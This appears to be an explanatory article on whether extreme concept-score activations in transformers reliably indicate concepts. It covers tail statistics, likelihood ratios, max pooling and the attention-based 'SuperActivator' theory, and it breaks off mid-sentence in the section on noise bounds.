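# Extreme activations in transformers: evidence of a concept or noise?

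## What are activation distributions, tails and concept scores?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often pick a human concept, such as a dog, anger or a counterclaim in an essay, find a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to it, and measure how far each token points in that direction. The measurements are noisy, and the values for tokens that show the concept overlap over most of their range with the values for tokens from inputs without it. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the highest values.

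### One token's path through a transformer

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which twelve layers then update one after another. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons). These components take a rescaled copy of the vector as input and add their output to the original, so the vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components added. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is any single number that the model computes for one token, such as a neuron's output or one coordinate of the residual stream.

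An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its input coordinates, called the pre-activation, and applies an activation function to it. *IGLU* (Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto, 2026) describes the two most common activation functions. ReLU keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. GELU, a smoother function used in GPT-2, multiplies the sum x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so a sum of 3 stays almost unchanged and a sum of −3 becomes almost zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds it to the residual stream, so a large activation causes a large change in that vector's direction.

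Attention heads move information between tokens. The query-key part of a head settles where to look. For the token at position i the head computes a query vector, and for every token j that it can draw on, a key vector; the dot product of the two (multiply matching coordinates, then add), divided by a constant, gives a raw attention score. A softmax function turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output-value part settles what to write. Two matrices, W_V and W_O, transform each token's vector, and the head adds the weighted average of the results to token i:

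x_i → x_i + Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here α_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. Some tokens, often the first in a text, receive a large share of the weight whatever they contain. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

### From labelled examples to a concept score

A concept vector is a direction in a model's internal space that researchers use to represent a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), whose results started much of the present argument, builds these vectors in several ways. The simplest is to average the vectors of all positive examples, meaning those that contain the concept. Another is to train a linear separator, a classifier that splits positive from negative examples with a flat boundary, and use the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The average includes everything the positive examples have in common, relevant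 or not, while the separator favours whatever distinguishes them from the negatives.

Other methods find candidate concept vectors without labels. The k-means algorithm sorts token vectors into groups (Goldberg and colleagues use 1,000), and the centre of each group becomes a candidate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each token vector as a sum of a few of them. Each feature is also a candidate. Labels are then used to choose the candidate for a concept such as "dog". Goldberg and colleagues keep the one that detects the labelled concept best on validation data.

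A token's concept score is the dot product of its vector with the concept vector. Suppose three tokens labelled "dog" have the vectors (2, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (4, 2, −1). The concept vector is their average, (3, 1, 0). A new token at (2, 1, 5) scores 3×2 + 1×1 + 0×5 = 7, and one at (0, −1, 4) scores −1. A token at (0, 1, 500) scores only 1, because the concept vector's third coordinate is 0. If the concept vector were (3, 1, 0.1) instead, the same token would score 51, higher than any of the three "dog" tokens.

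To test whether concept scores are meaningful, researchers compare the scores of two groups of tokens. In-concept tokens are those labeled with the concept, such as the image patches that cover a dog or the words of an angry sentence. Out-of-concept tokens come from inputs that do not contain the concept. Goldberg and colleagues leave the background patches of dog pictures out of both groups, because attention may already have copied dog information into them.

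### Describing a distribution

An activation distribution is the histogram of the scores of many tokens. Its 98th percentile, or 0.98 quantile, is the smallest value with at least 98 per cent of the scores at or below it. The upper tail is the highest few per cent of the scores, and the rest is the bulk.

Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of a distribution. Skew is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail lies above the mean. Kurtosis is the same calculation with fourth powers instead of cubes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) gives the usual reference points for kurtosis, which are about 3 for a normal distribution, more for an exponential one and less for a uniform one. A few large values can greatly change both skew and kurtosis. If nine tokens score 0 and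 a tenth scores 10, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 3, the skew is about 2.7 and the kurtosis is about 8.1.

An activation distribution can run over the coordinates of one token's vector or over many tokens. *From Attention to Activation* computes kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token's vector, so a high value means that some coordinates are extreme compared with the others. This has no bearing on whether the token's dog score is extreme compared with other tokens' scores.

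Most activations follow a roughly normal distribution or a Laplacian one, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on either side. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, ran ordinary web text through Meta's Llama-3-8B and plotted its activations at four points in the layer. The values entering the attention and MLP blocks looked roughly normal, while those inside the blocks looked Laplacian. *Expected Attention* (2025) also finds a near-normal shape for hidden states, apart from a few outliers. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most attention neurons centre on zero with a normal or double-exponential shape, but a minority sit away from zero, and some have two peaks. In Goldberg and colleagues' plots, out-of-concept scores are roughly normal around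 zero at every layer.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

In probability theory, a distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The standard example is a power law, where that chance falls like x^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the chance of exceeding it by about 22,000 for an exponential tail, e^(−x), but only by four for a power-law tail with α = 2. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) uses this strict definition and classifies a matrix as heavy-tailed only if a power law fits significantly better than an exponential, but it analyzes the model's weights, not its activations.

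Papers on activations usually use "heavy-tailed" more loosely, to mean having more large values than a normal distribution would. *From Attention to Activation* gives the exponential distribution as an example of a heavier tail, though it is the borderline case that the strict definition excludes. Liu and colleagues call some activations heavy-tailed in the same passage that describes normal and Laplacian shapes, neither of which meets the strict definition. Goldberg and colleagues write that in-concept scores develop a "heavy positive tail", and they support this mainly with histograms and quantile comparisons, not a fitted tail index. The loose meaning is enough for their purpose, because they need some in-concept scores to lie above nearly all out-of-concept ones, and even a distribution with a hard upper limit could satisfy that.

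At least two groups have measured the tails of activations, but neither measured the tails of concept scores. In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted Student's t-distribution to the weights and activations of 30 networks to find better four-bit number formats for compressing models. This distribution is a bell curve that is nearly normal when its parameter ν is large and has a power-law tail with index ν when ν is small. The average ν for activations was 2.98 in LLaMA2-7B, 1.67 in Mistral-7B and 5.91 in OPT-1B, all language models. Taken literally, these values mean the tails are heavy in the strict sense. But the group judged the fit by the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, which tends to lie in the middle of a distribution, so a good fit by this measure is weak evidence about the most extreme 1% of values.

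Kang and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which computes α from the largest observations. For pre-activations they report 20.7 in GPT-2 Small and 23.2 in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. With α at 20.7, doubling the threshold cuts the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about 1.7 million, so the tail is light for practical purposes. The number doesn't establish a power law either, because the Hill estimator returns an index whether or not the data have a heavy tail, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) warns. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for this kind of error, including goodness of fit and stability when the threshold changes. Kang and colleagues report the index without these checks. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Dotzel and colleagues', since the two groups measured different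 models at different points inside the network, but neither result can be applied to a dog score.

### From token scores to detection

Each token has its own concept score, but the practical question is usually about a whole input, such as whether a picture contains a dog. Max pooling reduces the token scores to one by taking the highest, and mean pooling does so by taking the average. An image with five tokens that score 0, 0.1, 3, 0.2 and −0.3 gets 3 under max pooling and 0.6 under mean pooling. The concept is detected if the pooled score passes a threshold. The tail fraction, δ, is the share of in-concept tokens whose scores exceed that threshold, so a δ of 0.05 means that only the top 5 per cent do. Goldberg and colleagues call a token above such a threshold in the upper tail a SuperActivator.

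Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a detector works. Suppose 10 of 100 images contain a dog, and the detector flags 8 images, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a dog, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of dog images that the detector flags, 6/10 = 0.6. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is high only when both are high. Raising the detector's threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

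### Three things called "extreme"

Papers on this subject use "extreme", "outlier" and "high activation" for three measurements that have little to do with one another.

A concept score is high or low relative to other tokens' scores along the same direction. Because the score is a sum over all coordinates, a token can have the highest score without any unusual coordinate if each of its 768 coordinates adds a small positive amount.

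An activation of a neuron or SAE feature is strong when it is high compared with that unit's own usual output. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found that most neuron activations across seven language models lay between −10 and 10. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers summarise a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly, and identifies polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, as the main obstacle. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead examines the whole distribution of a neuron's activations for each concept, including its skew and kurtosis. An SAE feature's activation is the output of a unit, but its dictionary entry is a direction and can serve as a concept vector.

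A massive activation is a value far larger than typical ones, found at one of a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream and on a few tokens. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports massive activations that stay the same size in particular coordinates whatever the input. The overall maximum is also fairly steady. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) scanned different 1,000-sample subsets and found that the standard deviation of the maxima was at most 10.1 per cent of their mean in every model tested.

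Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. If a coordinate holds the same huge value whatever the text, that value cannot indicate dogs, but a concept vector such as (3, 1, 0) may put no weight on that coordinate, so its highest scores could still be valid. A clean separation in dog scores also does not show that a neuron's strongest examples represent what it responds to, because many neurons contribute to one direction and one neuron can contribute to several concepts. If the concept vector is instead (3, 1, 0.1), the small stray component can let a massive activation produce a top concept score in text with no dog. Subtracting the average vector first, as Goldberg and colleagues do, removes what all tokens share but not a huge value that only a few tokens carry.

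Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that takes images and text, gives the region of the dog fairly high scores for both "animal" and "person", though no person is in the picture. Only the "animal" scores are high enough to count as SuperActivators. The dispute is over whether this pattern holds in general. If it does, the upper tail of a concept's scores reliably indicates the concept, while the bulk does not. The opposing view is that extreme values are often by-products of the model's internal processing rather than signs of the concept, and that weaker values carry information that a high threshold discards.

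## How can the top of a distribution separate inputs when the rest overlaps?

Two groups of tokens can have nearly the same scores over most of their range and still be easy to tell apart at the top, if a small share of in-concept tokens score far higher than almost any out-of-concept token. This follows from ordinary statistics, not from any special property of transformers.

### How much one score is worth as evidence

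The likelihood ratio at a score s compares how common that score is in the two groups:

Λ(s) = f_in(s) / f_out(s)

Here f_in and f_out are the densities (the heights of the smoothed histograms) of the in-concept and out-of-concept scores. A ratio of 1 means the score gives no evidence about the concept, and a ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as common among in-concept tokens as among the rest. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, cite the standard reason for using this ratio, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. By this lemma, when both distributions are known, no test catches more true cases than a threshold on the ratio with the same false-alarm rate.

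Suppose out-of-concept scores follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that 80% of in-concept tokens follow the same distribution, while the other 20%, the "marked" tokens, follow N(4,1). The ratio is then

Λ(s) = 0.8 + 0.2 e^(4s − 8)

The likelihood ratio, which is the density of a score among in-concept tokens divided by its density among other tokens, is 0.80 at a score of 0, 1.0 at 2, 11.7 at 3 and 597 at 4. A low score is weak evidence against the concept because most in-concept tokens also score low, but a score of 4 is very strong evidence for it.

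Suppose instead that every in-concept token shifts up a little, to N(1,1). The ratio becomes e^(s − 0.5), which still rises with the score, from 0.61 at 0 to 4.5 at 2 and 33 at 4. But only 0.13% of in-concept tokens score above 4, compared with 10% in the first case, so the tail helps identify very few of them.

The top of the distribution can separate inputs even if in-concept tokens don't have a higher average score. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews models in which signal and noise differ in spread as well as mean, and reports that the spread has a surprisingly large effect on what a test can detect. If in-concept scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, mean pooling can't detect the concept, but the likelihood ratio is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 200 at 4. It is also about 200 at −4, so the lower tail would be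 just as informative in this case.

### When the noise has the heavier tail

The ratio does not always rise with the score. The first example used normal curves, but Dotzel and colleagues fitted Student's t-distributions to LLaMA2-7B's activations (though not to concept scores), with an average ν of about 3. If unmarked tokens follow a t-distribution with ν = 3 and marked tokens follow the same curve moved up by 4, the ratio peaks at about 11 near a score of 4.6, then falls to 2.2 at 10 and 1.08 at 50. Far out in a power-law tail, a shift of 4 barely changes how rare a score is, so the most extreme scores provide almost no evidence.

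*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this, in work on the reward scores used to train language models. Suppose a score is the sum of a signal V and an independent error X. Suppose also that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. If the signal has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, then as t grows, the average signal among cases with V + X ≥ t approaches the average over all cases, so selecting the very highest scores selects for large errors and doesn't raise the average signal.

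A very high score can be evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for in-concept inputs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the rest. The ratio of in-concept to out-of-concept density is then 9.0 at a score of 4, 2.0 at 6 and 0.31 at 7. A massive activation that leaks into the concept score could produce such high out-of-concept scores.

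How the two groups' tails compare matters more than whether the in-concept tail is heavy. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of distributions: whether any test can detect a rare signal depends on the log-likelihood ratio at a suitable quantile of the noise.

### A worked example with whole images

In this invented example, an image has 200 tokens with independent scores. In an image without the concept, every score follows N(0,1). In an image with it, 40 tokens are in-concept. Of these, 8 (20%) are marked and follow N(4,1), while the other 32 follow N(0,1), as do the 160 background tokens. The detector uses max pooling, like that of Goldberg and colleagues.

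At a threshold of 4, about 10% of in-concept tokens pass, nearly all of them marked. Each marked token has a 50% chance of passing, so all 8 in an image fail about 0.4% of the time (0.5^8), and the detector finds about 99.6% of concept images. An unmarked token passes with a probability of 0.00003, so at least one of an image's 200 tokens passes in only about 0.6% of images without the concept.

Lowering the threshold to about 2.29 keeps 20% of in-concept tokens, and the extra tokens are mostly marked ones. But an unmarked token is about 350 times as likely to pass as before, and the detector fires on about 89% of concept-free images.

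| In-concept scores | Threshold | In-concept tokens kept | Concept images found | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% N(0,1), 20% N(4,1) | 4.00 | 10% | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 80% N(0,1), 20% N(4,1) | 2.29 | 20% | nearly 100% | 89% |
| All N(1,1) | 2.28 | 10% | 99.8% | 90% |
| All N(1,1) | 4.00 | 0.13% | 6% | 0.6% |
| All N(6,1) | 4.00 | 98% | nearly 100% | 0.6% |

With the uniform shift to N(1,1), a threshold that keeps the top 10% of in-concept tokens also fires on about 90% of concept-free images, and raising the threshold to 4 misses nearly every concept image. The top 10% of in-concept scores separates images in the first row only because those scores lie beyond nearly everything that noise produces. If the marked tokens there followed N(2,1) instead of N(4,1), a threshold that kept 10% of in-concept tokens would fire on about 96% of concept-free images.

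Good results from max pooling do not prove that the evidence sits in a small tail, as the last row shows. When in-concept scores follow N(6,1), nearly all of them are above the noise, and the maximum works just as well. Goldberg and colleagues note this, so they also vary the tail fraction δ while keeping the maximum rule.

Mean pooling is worse than the maximum at detecting large shifts in a few tokens but better at detecting a small shift in all of them. With a threshold that also flags 0.6% of concept-free images, it finds only about 41% of concept images when 8 tokens are marked, compared with 99.6% for the maximum. Under the uniform shift to N(1,1), it finds about 63%, compared with 6% for the maximum. Averaging adds up many small shifts, but it dilutes a few large ones with the noise of the other 192 tokens.

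If every token has an independent 4% chance of being marked, the likelihood ratio also gives the best way to pool the scores. The rule sums log(0.96 + 0.04 e^(4s − 8)) over the tokens and compares the total with a threshold. A token that scores 0 contributes −0.04, one that scores 3 contributes 1.1, and one that scores 5 contributes 8.8. The top few scores determine the result and the bulk has almost no effect, so taking the maximum alone comes close to the best rule here.

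### False alarms and the number of tokens

In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) retell a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5 on average.

The same mistake is easy to make with tokens. If p is the chance that one out-of-concept token passes the threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent tokens does is

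1 − (1 − p)^n

Goldberg and colleagues often compare in-concept scores with the 98th percentile of out-of-concept scores, and they report that most images with a concept contain at least one token above that percentile. But in an image with 200 independent tokens and no concept, about 4 tokens exceed it on average, and at least one does in about 98% of such images. So this finding is weak evidence that the tail separates images with the concept from images without it. Their detector avoids this problem because they take the highest score in each validation image, with and without the concept, and choose the threshold that gives the best F1.

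Longer inputs need higher thresholds. At a threshold of 4, going from 200 to 10,000 independent tokens raises the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 27%. A threshold of about 4.85 brings the rate back to 0.6%, and the detector then finds 83% of inputs with 8 marked tokens. The threshold rises this little only because the normal distribution has a light tail. If the noise had a power-law tail with index 3, the threshold would have to be about 3.7 times as high, and marked tokens at a fixed height would soon fall below it as inputs grew longer.

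Real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring patches of an image look alike and attention copies information between them. Suppose the 200 tokens form 20 independent groups whose members always share the same score. Then at least one token exceeds the 98th-percentile threshold in 33% of concept-free images, compared with 98% if all the tokens were independent and 2% if they all moved together. At a threshold of 4, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed about 0.6% however the tokens are correlated, because that is the sum of the 200 tokens' individual false-alarm probabilities.

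Correlation can also make detection less reliable. If the scores of the 8 marked tokens rise and fall together, they offer one chance to pass the threshold instead of eight, and detection drops from 99.6% to about 50%. A photograph of a wolf may also give high "dog" scores to a whole region at once, a false alarm that no calculation from N(0,1) noise would predict.

How often the concept occurs also matters. The odds that a token is in-concept, given its score, equal the odds before seeing the score multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one token in 1,000 is in-concept, a token that scores 4 in the first example (a likelihood ratio of 597) has only a 37% chance of being in-concept. Likewise, the detector that finds 99.6% of concept images and flags 0.6% of the others has a precision of 99% when half of all images contain the concept, 61% when one in 100 does, and 14% when one in 1,000 does.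 The threshold with the best F1 therefore depends on the mix of images in the validation set, and one tuned on common concepts may be too low for rare ones.

### The maximum is not always the best part of the tail

The top of a distribution can be informative even when its single highest value is not. Donoho and Jin study this in a general setting, asking whether n independent scores all come from N(0,1) or a small fraction come from N(μ,1). They choose μ below √(2 log n), which is roughly the largest of n draws from N(0,1), so that the scores from N(μ,1) do not simply lie above the rest.

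When n is very large, no test does better than the maximum if at most about n^(1/4) scores are marked. With between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) marked scores, other tests can detect signals too weak for the maximum to detect. For 200 tokens these limits are about 4 and 14, although results for very large n are only a rough guide at that size. In the image example, 8 tokens are marked, but the maximum still works because a mean of 4 is above √(2 log 200) ≈ 3.3.

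Donoho and Jin's higher criticism test counts how many scores exceed a threshold, compares the count with what noise would give, and takes the largest standardised excess over a range of thresholds. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores carry a signal and come from N(2.04, 1), while the rest are standard normal noise. Noise alone would put about 20,700 scores above 2.04, and the signal adds nearly 500, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.08, noise would put about 23 scores and the signal adds about 21, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. For weak signals like this one, the best threshold is twice the mean of the signal scores, where both kinds of score are rare but signal scores make up a much larger share.

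That result depends on the noise being normal. Liu and colleagues saw a Laplacian shape inside transformer blocks. With Laplacian noise, or noise with heavier tails in the same family, Donoho and Jin find that the most informative place is at μ and that the maximum does worse than higher criticism. With power-law noise, Arias-Castro and Ying show that higher criticism also misses signals that the likelihood ratio test can detect. Someone who uses only the maximum is therefore assuming that the noise has light tails.

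### Why concept scores might have this shape

So far the marked tokens have been an assumption. Sparse coding gives one reason to expect them. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, described a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

They learned 144 patterns φ_i from patches of 12 by 12 pixels. The idea is that each patch needs only a few patterns, and different patches need different ones. Each weight a_i is then close to zero for most patches and large for a few, so its histogram has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails in the loose sense. If a weight is exactly zero 95% of the time and normally distributed otherwise, its kurtosis is 3/0.05 = 60, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

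If a model represents "dog" in the same way, the concept is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. But Olshausen and Field's training method penalises weights that are not sparse, so the method partly produces the tails. The argument also holds only if the concept is active on just some of the tokens people label "dog". If it were equally active on all 40, the in-concept scores would shift as a group, as in the N(1,1) and N(6,1) cases.

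The argument also depends on the noise. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the central limit theorem: under certain conditions, a sum of many independent variables tends towards a normal distribution. The paper also shows that unnormalised excess kurtosis adds across independent variables. Normalising divides it by the squared variance, which grows faster, so the excess kurtosis of a sum of N equal sources is that of one source divided by N. Summing 100 of the sparse weights above lowers the kurtosis from 60 to 3.57, and summing 1,000 lowers it to 3.06, close to the normal value of 3.

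Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as two microphone recordings of two people talking, by searching for the directions along which the data look least normal. Mixtures of independent sources tend to look more normal than the sources themselves, so these directions are likely to be single sources. A heavy-tailed score would then suggest that a direction corresponds to one sparse source, but it doesn't identify that source.

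Transformers may mix sources in a similar way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data with sparse features and found that they could store more features than they had dimensions. One network placed five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each feature interferes with the readings of the others. If a reading is the dot product with a feature's unit vector, an active feature adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to the reading of each of the two corners further away. The networks still work despite this interference when features are rarely active at the same time. According to the paper's abstract, removing the interference "requires nonlinear filtering", and a threshold on a concept score is a simple filter of that kind.

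In this picture a concept score has two parts, the strength of the concept itself and the sum of all the interference:

s = a_c + Σ_j a_j (v_c · v_j)

Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, typically have a dot product of about ±0.036. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about 0.36. A token that carries the concept at strength 1.5 would score about 4 standard deviations above zero. Tokens without the concept would form a roughly normal curve around zero. These results are close to the invented example, and the curve matches the out-of-concept scores that Goldberg and colleagues plot.

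### Where the interference argument breaks down

The maximum depends on the tail of a distribution, which the central limit theorem describes much less accurately than the middle. For example, a sum of 100 sparse sources with a total kurtosis of 3.57 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 2 about 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution, so the two histograms would look almost identical. But the sum exceeds 4 about eight times as often as a normal distribution does, which would raise the false-alarm rate in the 200-token example from 0.6% to about 5% at a threshold of 4. Out-of-concept scores can therefore look roughly normal in a plot and still have a tail too heavy for the maximum to be reliable.

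The theorem also requires that no single source dominates, but a related feature can. "Wolf" and "dog" probably have similar directions in most models. If their dot product is 0.8, a strongly active "wolf" feature contributes far more to the dog score than a hundred unrelated features combined. Learned directions are also not random, as the pentagon shows.

The assumption that sources of interference are independent is another weak point, since grass, leashes and people all turn up in pictures of dogs. If 100 sources have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum is 3.3 times what it would be if they were independent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating from simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, feature B is present without feature A and can be mistaken for a weak A. In simultaneous interference, both are present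 and can be mistaken for one A at double strength. For independent features that each occur with probability p, the first case becomes rarer in proportion to p and the second in proportion to p², so rare and unrelated features seldom occur together. A threshold handles the first case well. In the second, both features raise the score, so a high score no longer shows how strongly the concept itself is active.

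In toy models, networks seem not to use overlapping directions for features that often occur together, which would limit interference between those features. It is uncertain how far this holds in large models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still treats a related problem, interference between a network's weights, as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour beyond single examples.

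Sparse features could thus explain why a few in-concept tokens stand out, but Goldberg and colleagues' theory does not rely on them. They start from a small asymmetry between the upper tails of in-concept and out-of-concept scores and derive how attention enlarges it. They list the origin of the initial asymmetry as an open question.

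## Can attention stretch the tail of a concept's scores?

Goldberg and colleagues analyse an idealised attention head that both attends to a concept and writes it, to show how attention could enlarge a slight asymmetry in concept scores. Each pass through such a head spreads the scores out, and under certain conditions it spreads the highest ones most. The mathematics is sound, but how much it explains in real models depends on the size of the effect and on how closely real heads match the idealised one.

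### Reducing a head to one number per token

Let v be a concept vector of length 1, so that token i has the concept score s_i = v·x_i. The head's query-key part compares two tokens through the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. The output-value part writes through the matrix W_O W_V. Goldberg and colleagues split each matrix into a part along v and a remainder:

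W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_k = γ v vᵀ + remainder

W_O W_V = λ v vᵀ + remainder

The positive numbers γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes along v. A head with both properties is a concept-aligned head, and the theory assumes at least one in every layer.

The matrix v vᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along v. If the remainders are zero, the raw attention score between tokens i and j is therefore γ s_i s_j, and token j's vector becomes λ s_j v before the head averages it with the others. Taking the dot product of the whole update with v leaves an equation in concept scores alone:

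s_i → s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

Here the weights α_ij are the softmax of γ s_i s_j over all tokens j. A token with a high score gives most weight to other high-scoring tokens and adds a fraction of their average score to its own. A token with a negative score gives most weight to other tokens with negative scores, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so its score tends to fall. A token with a score of zero gives all tokens equal weight.

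### Why differences between tokens grow

Let f(t) be the weighted average of the scores when each token j has a weight proportional to e^(t s_j). A token that scores s then moves to

T(s) = s + λ f(γs)

and every token in the input follows this same function T. Differentiating f gives the variance of the scores under the attention weights, so the slope of T is

T′(s) = 1 + λγ Var(s)

where Var(s) is the variance under the weights that a token with score s would use. A variance is positive unless all the scores are equal, so the slope is always above 1, and a function with a slope above 1 moves any two points further apart. If two tokens differ by Δ, their new difference is

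(1 + λγ V̄) Δ

where V̄ is the average of Var(s) over the interval between their scores.

For example, suppose an input has four tokens with scores 0, 0, 1 and 3, and λ = 0.2. If γ = 0.1, the top token's attention weights on the four tokens are about 0.17, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.42. The weighted average of the scores is 1.50, so the top token's score rises to 3 + 0.2 × 1.50 = 3.30.

| | Start | After one layer, γ = 0.1 | After one layer, γ = 0.5 |
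|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest tokens | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Middle token | 1 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Top token | 3 | 3.30 | 3.57 |
| Growth of the lower gap (0 to 1) | | 3.1% | 17.1% |
| Growth of the upper gap (1 to 3) | | 3.5% | 9.9% |

Both gaps grow in both cases, as the theorem requires, but the upper gap grows faster only when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0.5, the lower gap grows almost twice as fast as the upper one.

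### When the upper tail grows fastest

The second derivative of T explains the reversal. Goldberg and colleagues prove that

T″(s) = λγ² × (attention-weighted third central moment)

The third central moment is the skew multiplied by the cube of the standard deviation. Where it is positive, the slope of T rises with s, and gaps near the top grow faster than gaps lower down.

The skew has to be positive under the attention weights, which favour high scores. The four scores in the example have an unweighted skew of about 0.82. With γ = 0.1, the weights are fairly even and the weighted skew stays positive for every query score s from 0 to 3. With γ = 0.5, the top token puts 93% of its attention on itself, so most of the weighted distribution is at 3, with a thin tail below it, and the skew is negative. For these four scores, the weighted skew turns negative once γs exceeds about 0.34.

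Goldberg and colleagues omit this condition in a summary on DebugML, their research group's blog, where they write that existing skew grows across layers. The example with γ = 0.5 contradicts this broader claim, because the ordinary skew of the four scores falls from 0.82 to 0.79 in one layer.

Even when the condition holds, the asymmetry can be small. Applying the head with γ = 0.1 five times widens the upper gap by 22.1% in total and the lower gap by 20.7%, and raises the skew only from 0.816 to 0.821. In the sixth layer, the lower gap begins to grow faster than the upper gap. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but the size depends on γ, λ and the shape of the scores.

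The effect depends heavily on the shape of the input's score distribution. If a very long input has normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the attention-weighted variance is σ² whatever the query, so every gap grows by the same factor, 1 + λγσ², and the distribution stays normal. If the scores are instead exponentially distributed, with probability e^(−x) of exceeding x, the gaps grow more at higher scores. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, gaps between neighbouring scores grow by 2% per layer near a score of 0, by about 4% near 3 and by 8% near 5. A short input has too few extreme tokens to show the full effect, but this contrast is the strongest argument for the theory. An aligned head would widen normal noise without giving it a tail, but would lengthen the upper tail of an input that already had a longer one. The prediction for normal noise fits the roughly normal out-of-concept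 scores that Goldberg and colleagues observe at every layer.

### Why the stretching cannot last

As gaps grow, attention concentrates on the tokens with the highest and lowest scores, which Goldberg and colleagues call poles. They show that the total weight token i gives to all other tokens is at most

(N − 2) e^(−γ |s_i| δ)

where N is the number of tokens and δ is the distance from the relevant pole (the top one if s_i is positive, the bottom one if it is negative) to the next token. For the top token in the example, this limit is about 0.10 when γ = 0.5, and the actual figure is 0.06. When γ = 0.1 the limit exceeds 1 and carries no information. In an input of 200 tokens it drops below 1 only when γ |s_i| δ is above about 5.3. A pole attracts attention because of its concept score, unlike an attention sink, which Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trace in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*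 to heads that go dormant on some kinds of input.

Once positive tokens attend almost entirely to the top pole, each layer adds almost the same amount to their scores, λ times the pole's score. The differences between their scores then hardly change, while the scores grow by a factor of about 1 + λ per layer, so the ratio between any two of them approaches 1. At λ = 0.2, the distance from 1 of the ratio between a token's score and the pole's shrinks by about 84% over ten such layers. Gaps can still grow while ratios approach 1, because 101 and 103 are as far apart as 1 and 3 but much closer in relative terms.

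For the theory to apply, then, a model must be deep enough for the tail to separate but shallow enough that equalization has not caught up. Goldberg and colleagues place real transformers in this window. In the example, the window lasts five layers when γ = 0.1 but closes before the first layer when γ = 0.5. Background tokens' scores also rise. After five layers at γ = 0.1, the two tokens that started at 0 have reached 1.70, well above the middle token's starting score of 1.

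### How much noise the theorem tolerates

A real head also responds to directions other than v, and the rest of the layer writes to the residual stream as well. Goldberg and colleagues add two kinds of bounded noise. The remainder of the query-key matrix can change each raw attention score by at most Ξ, and everything else in the layer can change a token's concept score by at most E. A gap Δ then becomes (1 + λγ V̄) Δ plus an error of at most

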